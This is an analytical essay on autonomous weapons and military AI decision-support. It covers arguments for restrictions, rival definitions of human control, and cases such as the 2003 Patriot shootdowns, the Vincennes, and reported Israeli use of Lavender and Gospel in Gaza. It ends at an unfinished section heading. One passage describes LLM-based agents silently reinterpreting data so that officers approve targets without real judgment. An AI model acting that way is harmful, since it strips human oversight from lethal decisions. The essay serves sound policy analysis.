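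In *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, Gault (2026) interviewed Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's legal work on arms and the conduct of war. Gisel wants "specific limits and guardrails and restrictions" on decision-support systems that take the human out of the process, but the ICRC has not called for a moratorium.

Better AI would weaken some of the arguments for these demands but not others, so it matters which arguments a critic relies on.

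### Dignity

One argument against letting machines choose whom to kill would hold even if they never hit a civilian. Its first premise is that killing is so grave that whoever chooses the victim must recognise a fellow human being and understand what it means to end a life. Its second is that no machine can do this, because a machine processes people only as data that match a profile. If both premises are right, letting a machine make that choice wrongs the victim, even if the victim is an enemy soldier and a lawful target. Stop Killer Robots calls this "digital dehumanisation".

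More accurate AI does not answer the case against linking AI to weapons, because even a perfect classifier only classifies. But the best objection to that case is based on accuracy. Frightened soldiers shoot at imagined threats, and angry ones take revenge. A machine feels neither fear nor anger, and a drone can wait until someone shoots at it, because losing it costs only money. If machines killed six civilians where soldiers would have killed ten, insisting that humans do the killing would mean four more civilian deaths.

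The Access Now statement denies that AI has made war more humane. It points to the destructiveness of AI in practice, including the nearly 2,000 targets that the United States and Israel reportedly struck in Iran within 48 hours. That figure is little evidence of whether people would have chosen better targets for the same bombs. But more attacks can harm more civilians even if a smaller share of them go wrong. Soldiers who wrongly attack a civilian 5% of the time do so five times in 100 attacks. If software lowers the error rate to 2% but allows an army to make 1,000 attacks, the army does so 20 times. A general may answer that the extra attacks end the war sooner. A fair comparison would therefore measure civilian harm for the same military result, which the statement doesn't do.

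If autonomous weapons cause fewer deaths, someone who cares only about the number of deaths should drop the dignity argument. But the law of war also restricts how soldiers may be attacked. It forbids armies to use lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, although it lets them shoot the same soldiers dead. The idea that some ways of attacking people are wrong in themselves is therefore familiar, but it doesn't establish that autonomous attack is one of them. An artillery crew that shells a map square doesn't see its victims as individuals either. The crew has at least judged that enemies are in that square now, while an officer who sends a drone to search a district for six hours hasn't made that judgement about any place it attacks.

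The argument applies less directly to decision-support systems, because a person still chooses. The signatories try to extend it to them by saying that the choice must never be limited to accepting or rejecting a machine's recommendation.

### Judging a target in advance

The ICRC's main argument is legal. The law of war requires a person to judge whether an attack is lawful in the circumstances, and whoever activates an autonomous weapon has to make that judgment beforehand for every possible strike. The ICRC thinks this is feasible for some objects but hardly ever for people, whose circumstances vary too much for a stored target description to capture.

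The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The civilian is still protected from attack if the motive is personal gain, but becomes a lawful target if the theft is meant to help the enemy, because that counts as taking part in the fighting. A camera may show the same thing in both cases. A white flag is also ambiguous, because some states read it as surrender and others as a request to talk. An enemy submarine is much easier to identify as a lawful target, since it is unlikely to match the sonar signature of a merchant ship and its status as a military objective doesn't change from hour to hour.

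Better AI would address part of this argument, because it could tell a rifle from a shovel more reliably. But sensors may not be able to detect a thief's purpose, and whether civilian deaths would be "excessive" is a value judgment. The ICRC adds that the law assigns these judgments to people, so even a machine that always got them right would not relieve the commander of the duty to make them. An opponent of this view could accept that and still say that a commander who relies on a well-tested machine has made the judgment, just as one who relies on an experienced scout has.

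The accuracy a targeting system needs depends on what share of the people present are civilians. Suppose software classifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians correctly. In a town with 10 fighters among 1,000 people, it would flag nearly all the fighters and about 10 civilians as fighters, so about half of those it attacked would be civilians. On a front line with 990 soldiers and 10 civilians, it would flag about 980 soldiers and probably no civilians.

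The ICRC's case is hardest to make for the front line. It says only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic battles in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Its best argument is that wounded and surrendering soldiers are present wherever there is fighting. A swarm that cannot recognise them might leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be none.

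Opponents of a treaty say that existing law already covers AI weapons. They argue that a weapon that can't comply with the rules is already illegal, and that banning one that can comply would outlaw a lawful weapon. The ICRC partly agrees with the first point. It thinks rigorous legal reviews by each state should already produce many of the limits it wants. But states disagree about what the rules require, and each reviews its own weapons.

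Landmines were already subject to the same general rules when states adopted special restrictions on them in 1980 and tighter ones in 1996. A year later, a large majority of states banned anti-personnel mines altogether because they thought the restrictions had not worked well enough. A clear ban may rule out some lawful uses, but soldiers can follow it and outsiders can check whether they do. The case for such a ban will look weaker if machines ever become good at recognising surrender.

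### Who answers for a mistake

A court can try a soldier who murders a prisoner. If a drone attacks a farmer by itself, the officer who launched it did not choose the farmer, the programmer may have written the code years earlier in another country, and nobody can punish the drone. Critics conclude that such weapons will cause wrongful deaths for which no one is held responsible. They assume that we can blame someone only if we show that the person intended the harm or should have foreseen it, and that sometimes nobody will meet that condition.

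One objection is that commanders remain responsible. Blanchard notes in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that states agreed in 2019 that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use these weapons. The ICRC itself insists that a human always decides to launch the attack.

But saying who is responsible is easier than proving it. If testers had told the officer that the drone was reliable, convicting the officer would look unfair, but an acquittal would leave the farmer's family with nobody to hold to account. Guterres and Spoljaric make the more cautious claim that responsibility for errors becomes harder to establish. Human Rights Watch has the same worry about decision-support systems, because opaque software and classified contracts can keep victims from finding out why an army attacked them.

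This gap can also arise without AI. An officer who orders a strike using a faulty map may be blameless, and a government can pay compensation without finding anyone guilty. The argument is more troubling if armies can pass off reckless decisions as software faults. More accurate AI would reduce mistakes but would not settle who is responsible for the rest. Better records might do more to settle that. A drone's record of what its sensors detected and why it fired could give investigators more evidence than a soldier's memory, if the army let them see it.

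### Surprises

The law of war also forbids weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit, and an attacker cannot limit effects that they cannot predict. The ICRC compares using an unpredictable autonomous weapon to firing blind. It is especially worried about systems that keep learning after activation, and about swarms whose members may together behave in ways nobody planned. Human Rights Watch adds that tests only partly show how AI will fail, and that data from one war may be a poor guide to another.

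Soldiers and shells are unpredictable as well. Gunners know that their shells scatter, and the law lets them fire if the likely scatter is acceptable. By that standard, an AI weapon with a known error rate should be acceptable too.

Two forces with the same average error rate can still differ in how often they make many errors at once. Suppose 100 soldiers face a confusing scene, and each has a 1% chance of firing at a civilian, independently of the others. On average one of them will, and the chance that ten or more will is less than one in a million. Now suppose 100 drones run identical software that misreads 1% of such scenes. If all of them meet the same scene, the average is again one, but in 99 scenes out of 100 no drone fires at a civilian, and in the other all 100 do. Real soldiers share orders and rumours, so their errors are not wholly independent, but each soldier still judges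 the scene separately.

Engineers can probably do more about this objection than about any of the others. They can stop the software from learning after launch, test it for longer and avoid putting the same program in every drone. They need more predictable AI, not necessarily more capable AI. A model that recognises more kinds of object may fail in ways that are harder to foresee.

The ICRC does not make clear how far its proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would reach. In its legal analysis, it concludes that weapons whose machine-learning software can change during an attack are probably unlawful. In its final recommendations, it lists weapons that "incorporate machine learning" as likely to be unpredictable, without that qualification. Most modern image recognition relies on machine learning, so the second wording could cover most AI drones that choose their own targets, even if their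 software never changes after launch.

### Other users

An army that used autonomous weapons carefully might still help them spread to less careful users. Software is cheap to copy, and many of the parts are ordinary commercial goods. PAX points out that Nvidia's chips turn up in both Russian drones and American fighter jets. Blanchard lists the reasons armies want such weapons: they can make up for a shortage of soldiers, work without a link to an operator and, if built cheaply, are expendable. A militia would want them for the same reasons. Elizabeth Minor, head of policy at Stop Killer Robots (2026), warns that battlefield technology often passes to police forces and border guards. Better AI adds to this worry, because others have more reason to copy a weapon that works well.

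One objection to a ban is that it might bind only scrupulous governments and leave their soldiers facing machines they are forbidden to use themselves. The ICRC concedes that anti-personnel mines survive partly because military powers won't give them up before their rivals do. But it says that the number of mine victims has fallen greatly since the ban, and that the most successful bans came before anyone had fielded the weapon, as with certain exploding bullets in 1868 and blinding lasers in the 1990s.

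Comparing autonomous weapons to blinding lasers makes a ban look easier to achieve than it is. Armies gave up little when they renounced blinding lasers, because they can still shoot the same soldiers, whereas many officials expect autonomy to decide battles. It is also late for a ban in advance. Gault writes that Russian drones are already selecting which people to kill in Ukraine. Landmines are probably a better comparison, which suggests that some powers would refuse to join a treaty but that it could still save many people. A treaty could also stop companies in the countries that joined from selling such weapons to anyone else, whether or not Russia signed.

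### A ban or nothing

Governments are weighing many possible rules, but Blanchard complains that the public debate has narrowed to a "ban or bust" choice between a binding treaty and failure. The rules could be strict or loose, and cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm. They could begin as a political declaration or as guidance on existing law. Some policymakers fear that a modest agreement would prevent a better one later, while others see it as a first step.

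The criticism is only partly fair to the campaigners. None of the main groups wants to ban every autonomous weapon, but they do insist on binding law. The first two government summits on responsible military AI produced a "Call to Action" and a "Blueprint for Action", neither of which is legally binding. As the third opened in Spain in February 2026, Stop Killer Robots called the expected guidelines unenforceable and said they "aren't enough".

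The history of landmines partly supports each side. Weak restrictions did not prevent a ban and may have helped bring it about, but the ban took 17 years, and mines kept killing people in the meantime. Blanchard doesn't promise that more openness would lead governments to agree. It might show that they disagree more than they seem to.

### Public opinion

Campaigners often say that the public is on their side, and this has some legal weight, because the law of war itself refers to "the dictates of public conscience". Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, tested the claim with an online survey of 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries, early in 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate), and used a similar scale to say how far they agreed with general statements. The midpoint is 4. These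 are the average answers in five of the countries:

| Country | Agree that machines should never decide on life and death without human control | Appropriate: AI identifies targets for future air strikes | Appropriate: AI defence system destroys enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 6.13 | 4.67 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.92 | 4.15 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
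| France | 6.12 | 5.03 | 4.42 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.38 | 5.06 |

The fully autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but support for it fell below the midpoint only in Britain. People's general view of AI predicted their answers much better than moral objections to autonomous weapons did. Those objections lowered support for the fully autonomous system but made almost no difference to support for military AI as a whole.

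The public therefore seems to accept the campaigners' principle more readily than their proposals, and the survey gives little support to a halt on AI in targeting. The wording may explain some of this. Respondents who read that AI "identifies" targets were not told how long anyone would spend checking them. The autonomous system was defensive and destroyed "units", and Jungherr and colleagues expect moral objections to matter more if they asked about an offensive weapon.

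## What counts as human control over an attack

People in the nine-country survey strongly agreed that machines should not decide on life and death without human control, but the survey did not define human control. Governments and campaigners have not agreed on a definition either. They now use four competing phrases, which differ on what a person must know or do, who that person is, and how long before the attack the person may act.

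### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a small British organisation that campaigns against the harm weapons cause, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The British government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, but Article 36 thought the promise could mean very little. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls a weapon in some sense, and so does one who launches a drone and then stops monitoring it. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to rule out such cases.

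Article 36 asked for human control over every individual attack. In the law of war, one attack can include many shots, so an officer who sends six bombs at a bridge may judge the target once for all six. But there is no agreed limit on how large an attack can be. If a drone's six-hour search of a district counts as a single attack, an officer can claim to control it by approving the search, which makes Article 36's requirement much weaker.

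*Meaningful Human Command*, a paper that wants to replace the phrase, draws on two earlier reviews to list four elements that existing definitions share:

- The people who use the weapon have the training and information to make an informed decision.
- They can change its settings, switch it off or stop it from attacking a particular target, and they have time to understand what they see first.
- The weapon behaves predictably, and testers have established this.
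- Somebody is accountable for it at every stage, from design to disposal.

The standard of meaningful human control covers training and testing long before an attack as well as the final moment. How many seconds a real decision takes is a separate question. The standard doesn't require a person to approve every shot. A ship's automatic gun can meet it if the crew knows what might fly into range and can switch the gun off in time. A person in the loop who sees only a dot and a "fire" button does not have meaningful control.

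In recent statements to the UN expert group, Stop Killer Robots has described an adequate understanding of a weapon's effects, in the place where an army uses it, as a key component of meaningful human control. In March it also told the group that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without such control (Stop Killer Robots (2026)).

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The American standard comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires every autonomous weapon to be designed so that its users can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate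 because the right level changes with the setting. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon had missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity when it revised the directive.

The procedures that accompany the phrase are more specific. Testers must try each weapon against realistic enemies who adapt to it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its users intended, or break off or ask for instructions. Operators need displays they can understand and a clear way to switch the weapon off. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development and again before troops receive them.

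Supervised weapons do not need this senior review if they fire only at equipment and protect an occupied base or vessel from very fast or very numerous attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for other weapons in cases of "urgent military need".

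The directive's central sentence covers how weapons are designed. Users must separately act with "appropriate care" and within the law of war, but even a weapon with a well-designed stop button can leave its operator no time to press it. A draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026 would go further by requiring the department to ensure that personnel actually "exercise" appropriate judgment, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

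On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). If the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, it does not seem to have published the updated directive.

Trump asked for an update to the 2023 directive that ensures AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum mentions human oversight only once, in an accusation that America's competitors neglect it. But it requires AI to be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". An officer who learns of a wrong strike and changes the settings before the next one has arguably taken corrective action. If the new directive adopts this definition without the old safeguards, it could be weaker than the 2023 version.

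### The expert group's compromise

The *Rolling Text* (2025), a December working draft from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group consists mainly of government delegates. The phrase combines the American word "judgment" with the campaigners' word "control" and adds "context-appropriate", which Britain already used in its own policy.

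Early in 2026 the chair moved it from the part of the draft on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme that follows the talks. The move made it look more like a separate requirement.

The draft that delegates discussed in August would have prohibited using these weapons where the attacker cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law of war requires. It also called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and listed specific measures for human judgement and control. The ICRC (2026) argued that the prohibition puts into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

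The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript. States with different aims could all accept the text. Three days earlier, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch had praised the draft's emphasis on the human role as a valuable framework (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Turkey later stated for the record that the references to human judgment and control create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase, according to another United Nations transcript.

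The campaigners do not ask for constant direct control either, so Turkey's second point is less of a concession to officials than it sounds. Its first point matters more, because if the phrase adds nothing to existing law, states can go on disagreeing about what that law requires of autonomous weapons.

### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command*, by four researchers in Australia, proposes that commanders treat capable robots as armies already treat human subordinates under "mission command". The commander explains what subordinates should achieve and why, sets limits, and lets them work out how to do it. The researchers argue that constant supervision defeats the purpose of autonomy and depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

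In their worked example, a commander sends a robot vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital by a partly hidden route, and orders it to report back if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. A request for guidance doesn't get through to the commander, so the robot takes the detour. The commander approves the detour when the robot is already on the way.

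Most people would probably be glad that the rescue robot kept going after it lost its link. But an armed drone ordered to stay in one valley could lose its link, detect what looks like the enemy column just beyond the ridge, and attack because that serves the commander's purpose. The commander could refuse approval afterwards but could not reverse the attack. The proposal would be safer for weapons if a lost link always reduced the machine's freedom to attack, instead of increasing its freedom to act as it did in the rescue.

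A deeper conflict concerns prediction. The researchers want to shape the machine's choices with constraints and preferences rather than predict everything it will do, which they think may be impossible. The ICRC would ban an autonomous weapon whose effects its user cannot sufficiently predict. No general can predict every lieutenant either, as a defender of the proposal could point out, but a lieutenant knows what surrender is and can go to prison for ignoring it. The researchers themselves accept that mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, does not apply to machines.

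### The chain of command and the moment of attack

Officials usually place human control in the chain of command, with the people who set the rules, test the weapon and order its use. In his memorandum, Trump praises an "unbroken chain of command and accountability". NDTV reports that the Pentagon's unpublished targeting doctrine makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever automated tool they use. Campaigners look at the attack itself and ask who knows what the weapon is about to hit and can stop it.

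The officials are right that many important decisions come early. A crew with ten seconds can't correct a badly written identification rule, and a commander who closes the airspace over a base may prevent more mistakes than a person at a screen. The chain of decisions also gives investigators a list of people to question.

Everyone in a chain of command can do their job without anyone judging the actual target. Suppose a general orders attacks on enemy supplies, engineers certify a drone, lawyers review it and a captain sends it to look for lorries. None of them knows that the lorry the drone finds belongs to a bakery.

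Human control can also be weaker in practice than on paper. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps to teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives these figures. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but officials who rest their case on testing and monitoring should know whether the monitoring will happen.

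The control campaigners want would prevent an attack on the bakery lorry, at least if someone is watching and can recognise it. It also deals better with facts that change after the order, such as a soldier's surrender. Its weakness is that the person closest to the attack may depend entirely on what others have put on the screen. The power to stop the attack is of little use if that person has been wrongly told that an enemy is approaching.

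### What Admiral Cooper promised

In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American war effort against Iran, released a video about his forces' use of AI. They had hit more than 5,500 targets by then, according to the defence news site DefenseScoop. Cooper said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot and when to shoot. He added that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

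Cooper promised more than Directive 3000.09 requires. Read literally, his statement rules out letting a Patriot battery fire on its own at an incoming missile or a loitering munition decide when to strike. He presumably meant only American attacks on targets in Iran, and for those he committed to letting no program launch a strike without a person's decision.

A "final" decision need not be the best-informed one. An officer can make it after an hour with the drone video or by clicking "approve" on a line in a table. Cooper did not say whether people decided target by target or list by list, whether they saw the evidence or only the software's conclusion, or how often they refused. His "seconds" seem to refer to sifting data rather than to human review, and he did not say how long the review took. We can't work that out from the 5,500 targets either, because he did not say how many people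 shared the work.

Cooper is a commander and does not write the policy, so he may have overstated when he said "always". A month later, the Pentagon approved its new targeting doctrine, which foresees systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". Cooper repeated in April that humans "are always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). The doctrine says that in current human-in-the-loop practice, a human initiates actions. By that description, a person who launches a drone that searches for targets might count as in the loop, even though nobody approves the attack that follows.

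### The Patriot and the Vincennes

All four standards allow a missile battery to run in automatic mode if it fires only at missiles and its crew knows what else is in the sky and can stop the battery. The American directive does not even require a senior review.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to the British board of inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and chose to fire. The Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad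 for the threat in Iraq.

Ten days later another battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, but did not order them to fire. Because the battery was in auto-fire mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

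Campaigners can fairly say that both crews lacked meaningful control, since one had bad information and little time, and the other did not understand what its action would do. Officials can fairly say that the worst mistakes came earlier, in the identification rules, the training and the missing equipment. The coalition flew tens of thousands of sorties and Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, so even if misreadings were very rare, one was likely to involve a friendly aircraft eventually. Requiring a person to approve each shot would have helped in the second case, but it did not prevent the Tornado from being shot down.

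The case of the USS Vincennes is harder to reconcile with trust in human judgement. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, the American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them and sending a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters.

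The crew misread or misreported the data under stress. There is no sign that anyone looked at the correct reading and rejected it, although the crew is often said to have overridden the machine. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude, and he had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire.

The Vincennes attack would have been consistent with Cooper's promise, because a human made the final decision. It also met the requirements of human command, because the captain had the authority and used it. Whether it met the campaigners' standard depends on what "information" means, since the correct information was available on the ship but did not reach the captain. If meaningful control requires the decision-maker to understand the target, the captain did not have it. That seems the better reading, but it is awkward for campaigners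 because it implies that a person can lack meaningful control over a weapon that isn't autonomous.

An automatic mode might also have shot down the airliner if it had been programmed to fire at anything that approached and ignored radio warnings.

### Any tank, and two hundred targets

If an officer sends a drone to attack any tank it finds within a certain area, the American directive treats the drone as an autonomous weapon. The officer has not chosen a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of tanks but not a type of tank. The Pentagon may therefore field the drone only after senior review or with a waiver. If the officer had picked out one formation on a reconnaissance picture, the same drone could count as semi-autonomous and skip the review.

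That distinction is hard to apply in practice. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether the drones are still attacking the group that a person selected.

Meaningful human control depends mainly on how long the drone searches, how large the search area is, and who else is there. These facts indicate the danger better than whether the tanks belong to one formation, but they are harder to write into a procurement rule.

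Suppose that software proposes 200 buildings and an officer approves them all in one sitting. Crews then bomb each building at its listed coordinates. The table lists a verdict for each case. Several verdicts are matters of interpretation, and those on the older cases apply standards that did not exist at the time.

| Case | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Expert group's wording | Meaningful human command |
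|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery fires automatically at missiles | Enough, if the crew knows the airspace and can stop it | Enough, with no senior review | Enough, if the effects are foreseeable and limited | Enough |
| Patriot shootdowns, 2003 | Not enough | Permitted kind of weapon, but poor training and testing | Doubtful for the automatic shot; the Tornado is outside its scope | Not enough: the system was not fit for the task |
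| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Not enough, if control requires understanding | Enough, though the displays were poor | Outside its scope | Enough |
| Drone attacks any tank in an area | Enough only for a short search of a small area without civilians | Enough after senior review | Depends on the context, and states disagree | Enough, if the orders set clear limits and the drone is reliable |
| 200 targets approved in bulk | Not enough, unless someone judged each target | Enough: the software is not covered | Outside its scope | Probably enough, if the commander set the criteria |

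The sharpest disagreement is over the bulk list. Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so it does not cover the program that wrote the list. The bombs comply with the directive because an operator selected their targets, regardless of how long the selection took. The directive requires two rounds of senior review for a drone that looks for tanks in an empty desert, but none for a program that proposes 200 buildings in a city as targets.

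Having a person at the end of the process also doesn't necessarily restore the judgment lost earlier. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, makes this argument about agents built on large language models, which can decide what data to collect and what the data mean. Such an agent might compare a drone video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of a "small convoy" and conclude that the mismatch is a warning sign. An officer who later sees only a marked target can't easily tell that this was an interpretation. Davidovic concludes that some of these agents are incompatible with human judgment and control, but thinks a ban is unrealistic. The argument is strongest where the officer can't see the original data. If analysts who haven't seen the agent's conclusion check the same sources, they can restore much of the lost judgment, though the process loses some of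 its speed.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating software that combines sensor data and selects targets as itself a weapon system. That would close the gap in the directive, but a loose definition could also cover a program that only sorts photographs. A narrower rule could cover software whose proposals reach the attackers without an independent check. Whoever applied that rule would have to find out what the officer with the 200 buildings did before approving them.

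## When time pressure turns machine advice into a machine decision

If the officer with the 200 buildings approved them all without checking any, the approval made no difference to what the crews bombed. Critics of military AI build a general argument on cases like this:

1. A weapon is autonomous if a machine in fact selects its targets.
2. When software proposes a target and a person approves it, the person has selected the target only if able to check the proposal.
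3. Checking takes time.
4. Armed forces often don't give their reviewers that time.
5. Therefore a system that officially only advises can work as an autonomous weapon.

Blanchard and Bruun call a system a "de facto" autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves whatever it recommends. Amoroso and colleagues describe the operator's role in such a system as a "procedural façade of control". If they are right, a treaty that covers only autonomous weapons would miss some of the systems its supporters most want to stop, and the assurance that a human is in the loop would mean little.

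### When approval makes a difference

Read literally, the definition of an autonomous weapon excludes every system with an approval button, because clicking "approve" is a human action, however fast people do it. The critics must therefore mean that the machine selects the targets if the person's approval has no effect on which targets the army attacks. One test is to imagine replacing the reviewer with a timer that waits twenty seconds and then approves. If the army would attack exactly the same people, the software was choosing them.

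The number of targets a reviewer rejects doesn't show whether the reviewer is checking them. Suppose 10 of 100 proposed targets are wrong. A reviewer who checks the list might reject 10 targets and catch eight of the mistakes, while one who rejects 10 at random would catch one on average. An army could test whether a reviewer is checking by adding known mistakes to the list and counting how many the reviewer approves.

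People often approve things they can't check themselves. A general who signs a target list prepared by thirty analysts hasn't listened to the intercepted phone calls, but the analysts chose the targets, so nobody would say a machine did. The argument therefore has to apply to the whole chain of people. At least one of them must be able to examine the evidence, and the others need a good reason to trust that person. Two approvals are no better than one if both rely on the same output from a program.

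The time a check needs depends on the question. An analyst can recognise a tank on live video in seconds. Finding out whether a man belongs to an armed group may take hours, because somebody has to establish who uses his phone, what he said on it and whether he has since left the group. Software can shorten this work by putting recordings and photographs on one screen, but a reviewer who reads only the program's summary of them hasn't checked the program.

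### Half an hour to judge a nuclear warning

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish *inherent* time pressure, which comes from the threat itself, from *induced* time pressure, which comes from an armed force's own choices, such as the pace it demands or the number of targets it wants.

Their example of inherent time pressure is nuclear early warning. A missile typically lands less than 30 minutes after launch. In that time officers must detect it, work out whether the attack is real and brief a leader who may order retaliation. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster analysis of sensor data will give the leader more time to decide.

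Amoroso and colleagues doubt it, because officers would have to spend time checking the AI. Tests measure a system's average accuracy, but they can't show whether a particular alarm is one of its rare errors. Machine-learning systems also make mistakes that a person looking at the same data would easily avoid. And officers may be unable to find out quickly why the system raised the alarm.

Suppose analysts now need eight minutes to interpret the data and AI would need two. The leader gains six minutes if everyone accepts the result without checking it. If officers take four minutes to check it, the gain shrinks to two. If they take ten, the leader has four minutes fewer than before.

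Skipping the check would be reckless because real attacks are so rare. A system that assesses 1,000 sensor events a day and mistakes one in a million for an attack will raise a false alarm about every three years. No country has ever fired a nuclear missile at another, so every alarm so far would have been false.

However, officers already check warnings from older systems. If AI needs no more checking than the analysis it replaces, it still saves time. Amoroso and colleagues claim only that verification "may" use up the time saved, and their reasoning supports that claim.

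A short deadline doesn't always make a person accept a machine's advice without question. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes, but he reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five. He was right; sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the warning. Petrov didn't have time to examine how the system worked, but he could judge its warning using knowledge of nuclear war that its designers had not built into it.

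Even in this case, some of the time pressure comes from the defending government's own war plan. The government must decide before the enemy's missiles land only if it plans to launch its own before the enemy destroys them. A government with enough missiles hidden in submarines can wait, because those will survive.

### Lavender and Gospel

Amoroso and colleagues' example of induced pressure is Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes three systems that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used there. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender scores people from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The third, Where's Daddy?, alerts users when a person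 on the target list comes home.

Lavender's developers trained it on data about known militants to find people with similar characteristics. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, reported that belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise a person's score, as could frequent changes of address or phone number. Many civilians also change address when war drives them from their homes.

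The systems greatly increased the supply of targets. Aviv Kohavi, the head of the IDF until January 2023, said analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and the machine produced 100 a day, 730 times as many. In December 2022 he had described a much smaller increase, saying the IDF now identified as many targets in a month as it once did in a year. The two statements probably count different things, but even a twelvefold increase would overwhelm a review team that stayed the same size. The IDF says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or more than 400 a day.

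In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing unnamed intelligence sources, described how officers reviewed Lavender's output (excerpted in Longreads, 2024). One source said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male. The army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence. It knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong, and that some of the people listed had only a loose connection with armed groups or none at all. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, who summarise Abraham's reporting, intelligence staff had checked samples of the list thoroughly for the first two weeks of the war, but stopped when the samples showed 90% accuracy.

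Checking a person's sex catches a woman whom the software has listed by mistake, but not a man. If a list of 1,000 names has 100 mistakes, 90 of them men, a perfect check of sex would still leave those 90 men wrongly listed as targets.

Amoroso and colleagues conclude from the reported error rate that Israel accepted the virtual certainty of attacking people it was not allowed to attack, and so broke the law of war. An error rate alone can't establish a violation, since human intelligence also makes mistakes and no rule sets a maximum. The reported practice is still hard to defend because, if the sources are right, the army knew that one name in ten was wrong and made little effort to find out which.

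The sources also said the pressure to hurry came from their superiors. One compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. Another told reporters that commanders were always pressing for more targets, according to Ynetnews. The people on the list did not create this pressure, since a man who has come home for the night will probably still be there in half an hour, which is enough time to check whether he is the right man.

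### Israel's reply and a disputed footnote

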